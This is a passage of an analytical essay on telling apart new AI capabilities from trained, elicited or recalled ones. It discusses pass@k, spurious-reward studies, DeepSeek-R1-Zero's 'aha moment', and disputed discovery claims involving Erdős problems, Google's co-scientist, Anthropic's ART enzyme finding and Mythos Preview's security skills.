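Errors in the filter can bias the result in either direction. If the filter misses direct examples, the model seems to have learned the skill without them, and so to have generalized more than it did. Dai and colleagues did not read a sample of their "indirect" sentences to see how many were really direct examples, though they expect few because the filters were strict. But a strict filter also removes material from which the model could have inferred the skill, so the model may seem more dependent on direct examples than it was.

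Removing data can also damage other skills. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered scores by a median of 11.4 points on that pattern, and by an average of 2.2 points on related patterns and 0.4 on unrelated ones. Filtering out a whole subject could do more damage to other skills. Pages about ciphers also give a model practice at counting and reciting the alphabet, so a developer who removes them should test those skills too. If those skills get worse, the model may no longer be able to carry out the cipher's steps, even if it could still infer the rule.

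## Skills that appear after reinforcement learning

To check whether a text taught a model a skill, a developer can remove the text from the corpus and train again. This is harder with reinforcement learning because the model writes much of its own training material. An attempt's score may depend only on its final answer, so the model can end up using a method that nobody wrote down for it.

Suppose a model can decode shift-8 messages after reinforcement learning but almost never could before. It may have learned the method during training, which would make the skill new. It may already have decoded such messages occasionally, in which case training elicited the skill by making those successes common. The rewarded tasks may also have been close to the test, giving the model practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, describes 15,000 logic problems used in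 reward training, including puzzles about cipher schemes. Those problems are therefore the first thing to check if R1's ability to decode a cipher seems surprising. Practice doesn't settle whether the skill is new, because rewards for ciphers could either teach a method or bring out one the model already had.

### What the rewards reinforce

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with a widely used method called GRPO. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt got a score, called its advantage:

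advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hardest problems therefore provide no training signal, although they are the ones that would require the model to do something new.

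Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. To find out what the training added, a tester has to know how often the model succeeded before it.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model has a probability *p* of solving a particular problem on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A tester compares the trained model with the base model from before reward training, giving the base model many attempts at each problem. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt (pass@1) has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If the base model solves the same problems when it gets enough attempts, it could already solve them before the training. If it fails hundreds of times on problems that the trained model solves, the skill is more likely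 to be new.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, programming and picture problems to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

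Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256, because it can concentrate the model's answers on fewer approaches. For example, a base model might solve one problem 10 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. If training raises the first figure to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 percent.

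A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it seldom solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, five of six problems had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The sample is small, but the programming results support the finding, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

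Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training does not give models new reasoning abilities. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to solutions the trained model had written, though they checked only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model however many attempts the models were given.

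Even if that conclusion is right, the base models did not have the capability if having it means succeeding reliably. A model that gives one correct answer in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is correct. Reward training made the models more reliable, but the developers had rewarded them for solving exactly this kind of problem, so they were trained for the capability.

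### When rewards add something new

Several later papers report that reward training does extend what a model can solve, but some of them allow too few attempts to answer Yue and colleagues, who found that base models sometimes needed more than 100 attempts to catch up with the trained ones. *KARL* (2026), on agents that look up information, reports that the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied rewards directly to a model saved partway through pretraining and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics problems.

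Cai and colleagues allowed 256 attempts per problem. Their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. But before the reward training in each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability. The model may have learned the new methods from the teacher, and the rewards may only have made them reliable. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reward training extended the range of problems a model could solve.

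Experiments with controlled pretraining data give clearer evidence. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that controlled how many steps the pretraining problems required. When pretraining included a limited share of problems with 7 to 10 steps, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 steps. The gain was smaller when pretraining had already covered the harder problems well. These models learned to solve longer problems of a familiar kind, which is generalization but not the invention of a new method.

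Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions, *f* and *g*, but never saw them combined as *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine them, and the ability carried over to new settings. *OMEGA* (2025) reports weaker results in mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved the separate skills, but training a model to find common divisors and polynomial roots did not help it solve problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a different strategy from the one the model had practised.

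*Select and Improve* (2026) shows how easily a tester could mistake choosing a method for inventing one. Before reward training, the researchers gave models example solutions that worked forwards, backwards, or some of each. A model that had seen both methods quickly learned during reward training which one suited which problem. Models that had seen only one improved on the problems that suited that method and hardly at all on the rest. A tester who saw only the scores before and after reward training might think the first model had discovered a strategy that was already in its examples.

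These results are compatible if the effect of rewards depends on the starting model. Qu suggests measuring beforehand whether the model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could do every step but did not improve, because no attempt combined the steps correctly. A modest number of complete example solutions was enough to start learning. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in an artificial setting, where the outcome depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to contain a success with the new behaviour.

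A zero at pass@256 can't distinguish a method the base model lacked from one it used extremely rarely. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. If a useful method appeared once in a million attempts, it would have appeared about five times during training, but a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly have missed it. For most purposes this hardly matters, since nobody could have used a method that rare, but a method can only be called "new" relative to a stated number of attempts.

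### Better scores from random rewards

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model's mathematics score could rise even when the rewards used to train it were unrelated to correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4 percent before this training.

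| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the 21.4-point gain must already have been in the model, either as a method or as memorized answers. Random rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

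Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and answers without it 28.0 percent. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 percent. This increase can account for only part of the gain in accuracy. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had not changed, going from 65 to 90 percent would have added about 8 percentage points, and using code every time would have added less than 12.

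Random rewards can strengthen an existing habit because of clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 percent either way. If random rewards push a token's probability outside that range, clipping on average brings it back. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall below its range but can't rise above it, because the upper limit would be 1.02, which is more than 1. The corrections therefore only push the probability up. Shao and colleagues gave this explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026, and warned that gains produced this way may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

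Much of the gain was available without any training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the same model scored 50.6 percent on MATH-500 with its chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a user's question, and 69.0 percent without it. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who credits reward training with better reasoning should at least show that it beats prompting with a few examples, which requires no training.

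Better prompting could bring out either mathematical skill or memorized answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and correctly answered 53.6 percent from the truncated text alone. The figures for Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none and correctly answered 2 percent. Qwen had almost certainly been trained on much of MATH-500. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the model's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH.

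Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates long arithmetic problems, so the model could not have seen the answers. With rewards for accurate answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, it made small, unstable gains on five-step problems and no reliable gain on ten-step ones. They concluded that contamination explained the gains from random rewards on MATH-500.

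The evidence for memory is strong, but this experiment changed more than whether the problems were new. Choosing a better method helps less with long sums with many decimal places than with competition problems. The researchers also replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that gave credit for close answers. Comparing two years of AIME problems is fairer. Random rewards raised the score on the 2024 exam by 10.2 points. On the 2025 exam, which the model could not have trained on, the rewards Shao and colleagues tested, other than the one for correct answers, changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The exam has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

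*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, describes the question as open. Besides clipping and contamination, it discusses a third explanation, that random rewards help models that are already strong. One argument for this explanation is that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family have also improved. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that recall of test problems does not fully explain the improvements. In its experiments, models trained with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether the prompts came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The same pattern appeared in OLMo, Qwen and Llama models.

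A developer can use random rewards as a control even without knowing which explanation is right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with random rewards. Without that control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from learning from correct answers.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known reported case of a skill emerging from rewards. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on example answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Partway through training, the model interrupted an algebra solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. Around then, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its responses. DeepSeek presented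 this as self-correction the model developed without anyone teaching it how to reason.

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and proposed to check its work. *DeepSeek-R1* reports in an appendix that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" (written-out reasoning) in pretraining, which is a likely reason. Some web pages in the pretraining data also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero corrected itself more often than its base model did, but pretraining had included examples it could learn from.

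Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. One model went from 10.8 to 91.4 percent on MATH-500 and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In OLMo-3, the word became common before reinforcement learning, during a later stage of pretraining whose data included worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

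The word is only a rough sign of the behaviour, since a model can check a step without writing that it is doing so. Kou and colleagues looked for other openings, such as "hold on" and "let me check", and found that these had not replaced it. Accuracy can evidently improve a lot without visible self-reflection. Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero's answers with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

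Liu and colleagues also question whether the steady growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers is a sign of emerging reasoning. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token of a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. Training therefore favors longer wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, along with a related bias, wrong answers stopped growing longer and accuracy did not fall. Some of the growth may therefore have come from the training formula and not from the model discovering that longer thinking helps.

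### The origin of Claude Mythos Preview's security skills

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote on Anthropic's behalf, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They said the skills had "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

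In one test using Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* misreported Anthropic's statement as a claim that the company had not trained the model on security-related tasks. A developer that rewards a model for repairing security flaws has trained it on security-related tasks, but could still say that it never explicitly trained the model to attack anything.

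A rival explanation is that Anthropic did reward the model directly for security tasks, though this is speculation from outside the company. The gains were enormous in security, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas, and a sudden jump in one skill often follows targeted training. Security would also suit reward training well, because there is plenty of free software to practise on and a program can check whether an attempt worked. Anthropic already tested its models' security skills, so it had tasks it could have turned into training environments.

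The argument is plausible, but uneven gains are weak evidence for it. An attack may need many steps to succeed in a row, so a modest general improvement can produce a sudden jump in success, just as it can when an answer counts only if every token is right. Anthropic also reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks outside security, which fits a broad improvement. However, Opus 4.6's two successes show that an earlier model could already do the task very occasionally, and rewards work well from that starting point. Direct training would therefore have been feasible, but neither observation shows whether Anthropic did it.

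Anthropic's statement clearly supports only the weakest of the five readings of "never trained for", that nobody aimed at the skill. It might also mean that the model got no labelled examples or rewards for the skill, but "explicitly train" doesn't specify that. The stronger readings are almost certainly false, since books and web pages describe many known security flaws and how people have exploited them. Training on ordinary programming probably also overlapped with the skill. DeepSeek's reward tasks for R1, for instance, included 8,000 bugs to repair, and some bugs are security flaws. Anthropic's contamination checks on Mythos Preview don't settle the matter, because they were checks for memorized test items, not for practice at the task.

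As of early December 2026, Anthropic did not appear to have said whether the model's reward training included security tasks. A list of its training environments would mostly answer this if it described what earned a reward and included tasks bought from other companies. Security scores from versions saved before and after reward training would show when the skill appeared, and pass@k on the earlier version would show whether it could already succeed at least once in k attempts. If the list did include security tasks, Anthropic could repeat the reward training from the same pretrained model with other programming tasks in their place. General improvement would be enough to explain the skill if the new model were nearly as good at security, but a much worse result would mean that the security tasks had taught or elicited a large part of it.

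## Discoveries whose answer may already have existed

A result can be correct and new to the people who report it, and still have been in the model's training data, in the prompt, or on a web page the model found while it worked. Someone has to check whether the answer already existed, unlike with a benchmark, where everyone knows that it did. If the answer is new, the discovery looks like the best possible evidence that the model can do something nobody taught it, because nobody could have trained the model on that answer.

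People who announce discoveries often conflate whether the result is true, whether it is new, and whether the model derived it, meaning that it worked the result out instead of finding or recalling it. The answers can differ. A student who proves a theorem without knowing that it was in a textbook a century ago has derived something true but old. A librarian who finds the theorem in that textbook has a true result but did not derive it. A proof can also be original but wrong.

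For a claim about an untrained capability, what matters most is whether the model derived the answer instead of recalling it. Novelty is mainly evidence of derivation, because a model can't recall an answer that nobody ever wrote down. A rediscovery would be equally impressive if we could be sure that the model had never been exposed to the answer, but we rarely can. A "new" result can be new to the person announcing it, missing from the published literature, or unknown to anyone, and only the last rules out recall completely.

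### Ten problems "listed as open"

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists them and labels each one open or solved.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made significant partial progress on eleven more, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all had been open for decades.

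Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to The Decoder, "open" on his site means only that Bloom himself doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake.

Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years earlier. Given that history, people should have been wary of assuming that a problem listed as "open" was still unsolved.

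The ten solutions were therefore old, and GPT-5 had not derived them. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". That seems unfair, because by Bloom's account GPT-5 found references, and Weil's post presented them as new solutions. Finding the references was also useful, since a paper can solve an Erdős problem in different terminology without mentioning Erdős, and a search for the usual keywords would miss it. But finding them is evidence of skill at searching the literature, which is a different capability from solving open problems.

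Mistakes like this are likely whenever someone runs a model over a long list of open problems. Suppose a list has 600 problems, and its maintainer has missed existing solutions to 30 of them. A model with web search finds ten of those solutions and solves one in 200 of the 570 problems that really are open, or about three. Ten of its 13 successes are then old results, even though the list was 95 percent correct. Problems with existing solutions are overrepresented among the successes because they are much easier for the model. Each success therefore needs its own literature search, even if the list is generally reliable.

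### A hypothesis about stolen tails

In the case of Google's AI co-scientist, the answer had not been published. Google Research announced the system in February 2025 and described it as "intended to uncover new, original knowledge". It is a group of agents, built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model, that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses.

One test used a question from José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa at Imperial College London, who study mobile genetic elements, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria. The elements in this case spread with the help of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers wanted to know how the same elements get into different species. After years of work, they had found that the elements use the tails of other viruses, but they had not published this because a patent was pending.

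Within two days the co-scientist proposed the same explanation. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to ask Google whether it had access to his computer. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system had received only Dias da Costa's research question, introduction and list of references, and concludes that the system could not have had access to the result.

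That conclusion is too strong. The material included the team's 2023 paper about how this family of elements steals phage tails in order to spread. At that time, the researchers thought an element could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside cells. So the system already had the central idea. It only had to drop the restriction that had held the researchers back, and it may have done so by overlooking it.

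As far as the team's experiments could show, the hypothesis was true, and it did not appear in the literature. The system seems to have derived it, but the prompt supplied most of the idea. The result is consistent with the claim that the system can combine published findings into a good hypothesis, but not with the claim that it reached this one unaided. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, and called the Google study "more of a showcase paper".

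The comparison between two days and ten years, which made the story famous, is also misleading. The ten years included the experiments that tested the hypothesis, and the co-scientist did no experiments. The team's work in those years also produced the 2023 paper, so the system started from a point that the team had taken most of the decade to reach.

A fairer test would be to rerun the system several times without the 2023 paper in the prompt and count how often it still ranked the right hypothesis first. But the paper could have been in Gemini's training data. A better test would use questions whose key papers all appeared after the model's training cutoff. It would also use many such questions, because one correct hypothesis doesn't show how often the top-ranked one is right.

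Nobody withdrew anything in this case. In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Dias da Costa described the finding modestly, saying AI has the potential to "synthesise all the available evidence" and point researchers to the most important questions. Google DeepMind (2026) published later research on the system in *Nature* in May 2026 and began offering a tool based on it to individual researchers.

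### Repeats beside an enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of much modern gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria. Claude found another pattern of repeats in phages, beside a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

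The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (AI agents discover an unknown enzyme system with only high-level search direction from humans) that Claude received a single prompt to search a very large set of DNA sequences for interesting new reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours, narrowing nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent, looking at the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, found a row of evenly spaced repeats. It compared them with known families, counted them, searched the literature and reported the system to people as new.

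The repeats exist and are active in some way. In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues found that an infecting phage makes a lot of RNA from them, in separate pieces. But the researchers don't know what the system does and have not shown that the enzyme works, so some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) cites a widely shared post arguing that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery is finding out what it does.

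Novelty is harder to judge. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the repeats and accessory protein that accompany it. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this in a New York Times story, also published by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

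Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) summarizes what Mestre told the newspaper. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had studied them for four years without publishing and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre was worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper, "Many of us know about these systems."

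Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to such transcripts. Both sides can be right about novelty, because ART may have been familiar to several specialists without appearing in the literature.

It is still unclear how Claude came to flag it. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, Claude did not learn of the repeats from the Copenhagen team's conversations, but outsiders can't check this. The statement doesn't address the simpler possibility that someone who had heard of the repeats wrote a prompt that steered the search towards them. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's. He did not allege deliberate copying,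 and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. By mid-October, though, Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) had the words "stolen scientific discovery" in its headline.

Anthropic's documents differ slightly on what humans did. According to Bot Mutiny, the announcement limits the human role to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report describes a first phase that ran without human intervention and a second in which "the authors directed the analysis" while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". These differences need not affect the original find, which came in the first phase, but they make the exact wording of the prompt more important.

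The best evidence that Claude derived the result is in the records of its work. Yoon and colleagues say the transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognizing the repeats. They also say they traced this to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it hard to believe that Claude simply recited a description of ART. But Claude could still have had a hint. If it had already learned that this enzyme was worth examining, it would also have read the DNA beside it, and the same signals would have responded.

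Anthropic could test this by inserting invented repeats beside ordinary enzymes in a copy of the database, starting the agents with the same prompt, and counting how many of the invented arrays they report. No one could have told the model about these arrays, so a high count would show that Claude can notice such patterns without a hint. The count would also measure how reliably it does so, which a single find can't. A high count would not prove that Claude found ART that way, but it would make the other explanations unnecessary. As of mid-October, neither side had published evidence that settled the matter.

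### An old fix in related code

A dispute arose in April 2026 over a security flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Anthropic had cited the discovery as one example of the model's skill in security, though the origin of that skill is uncertain. A critic pointed out that programmers had fixed the same flaw in related code in 2007.

If the two pieces of code match as he describes, he has shown that a fix for this kind of mistake had been public for almost two decades. The fix may well have been in Mythos Preview's training data, but that is an inference, as is the claim that the model found the FreeBSD flaw by recalling the fix. A model with general knowledge of how programs go wrong could also find the flaw by reading the code.

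The earlier fix is, if anything, evidence that the flaw was real, since other programmers had already decided that the same code was defective. The flaw was also new in the sense that matters most to people who run FreeBSD, because it was still there. But the 2007 fix weakens the idea that the model had discovered a kind of mistake nobody knew about. In benchmark terms, the fix is something like a semantic duplicate, though recognizing a known mistake in different code is still more than reciting it. Human security researchers also check whether a flaw found in one program exists in related programs.

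A tester could learn more from two comparisons. The first would give the model the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. A model that was only matching the code to a remembered flaw might still report the flaw, while one that had analysed the code should not. The second would compare how often the model finds flaws related to published ones with how often it finds equally difficult flaws that are not. If the rates were similar, the 2007 fix would hardly matter to the general claim, even if it had helped the model in this case.

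### A conjecture from 1946

In May 2026, seven months after Weil's deleted post, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946, and this result held up.

The conjecture is about distances. Put *n* points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that points in a suitable grid give at least

*n*^(1 + *c* / log log *n*)

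such pairs, where *c* is a positive constant. As *n* grows, the exponent sinks towards 1, so the count grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. To disprove this, one has to find arrangements of more and more points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero.

Mathematicians outside OpenAI checked the proof, which settled whether it was correct. The case for its novelty depends mostly on how well known the problem is. In October 2025, the only evidence that the ten problems were unsolved was that one man didn't know of a solution. The 1946 conjecture, by contrast, is among the most famous in its field, and many people had worked on it over 80 years. Anyone who had published a disproof would have wanted the credit, and everyone who wrote about the problem afterwards would have had to cite that disproof.

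The formula for an empty search of training data also applies here. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a solution to some problem exists in print. If one person would find half of such solutions by reading, and has found none, the chance falls only to 11 percent. If a whole field would find 99 percent of them, and has found none, the chance falls to about a quarter of 1 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why "nobody knows of a solution" is much stronger evidence that none is in print when the problem is famous than when it is obscure.

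If no disproof existed, the model can't have recalled one and must have derived the result, though a full account of any such case has to include the prompt, in case a person supplied the main idea. The disproof is therefore strong evidence of generalization, but like Mythos Preview's olympiad proofs, it doesn't show that the model acquired the skill without training for it. One solved problem also doesn't show how many others the model tried and failed to solve.

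### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can check a proof by writing it in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Once Lean accepts a proof, there is no reasonable doubt that the statement it proves is true.

Lean doesn't check whether a proof is new, so one copied from a 1970 paper passes as easily as an original one. If someone had translated the ten old solutions of October 2025 into Lean, it would have accepted them all, and Weil's post would have been just as wrong. Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the problem the mathematician had in mind. This is a real difficulty with Erdős's problems, because he sometimes stated them ambiguously. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

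*FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 of the 652 problems listed as open on Bloom's site in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, on its own and with a budget of $300 per problem. Lean checks whether an answer is correct, but people still have to judge whether the problem was open. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, which should make that judgement more reliable, because mathematicians are less likely to have overlooked a solution to an interesting problem.

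OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the five AIs that Adamczewski and Bloom tested, solved two problems on a hard test, a score of only 3 percent. But the claim that was false in October 2025 has since become true in a general form. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), some of the first open mathematics problems that AI solved were Erdős problems.

This test will become less reliable over time, as other dated tests do, and Lean will accept a remembered solution as readily as a new one. Anyone who reports a new success will have to search the literature again, up to the model's training cutoff or, if the model could use the web, up to the day it answered.
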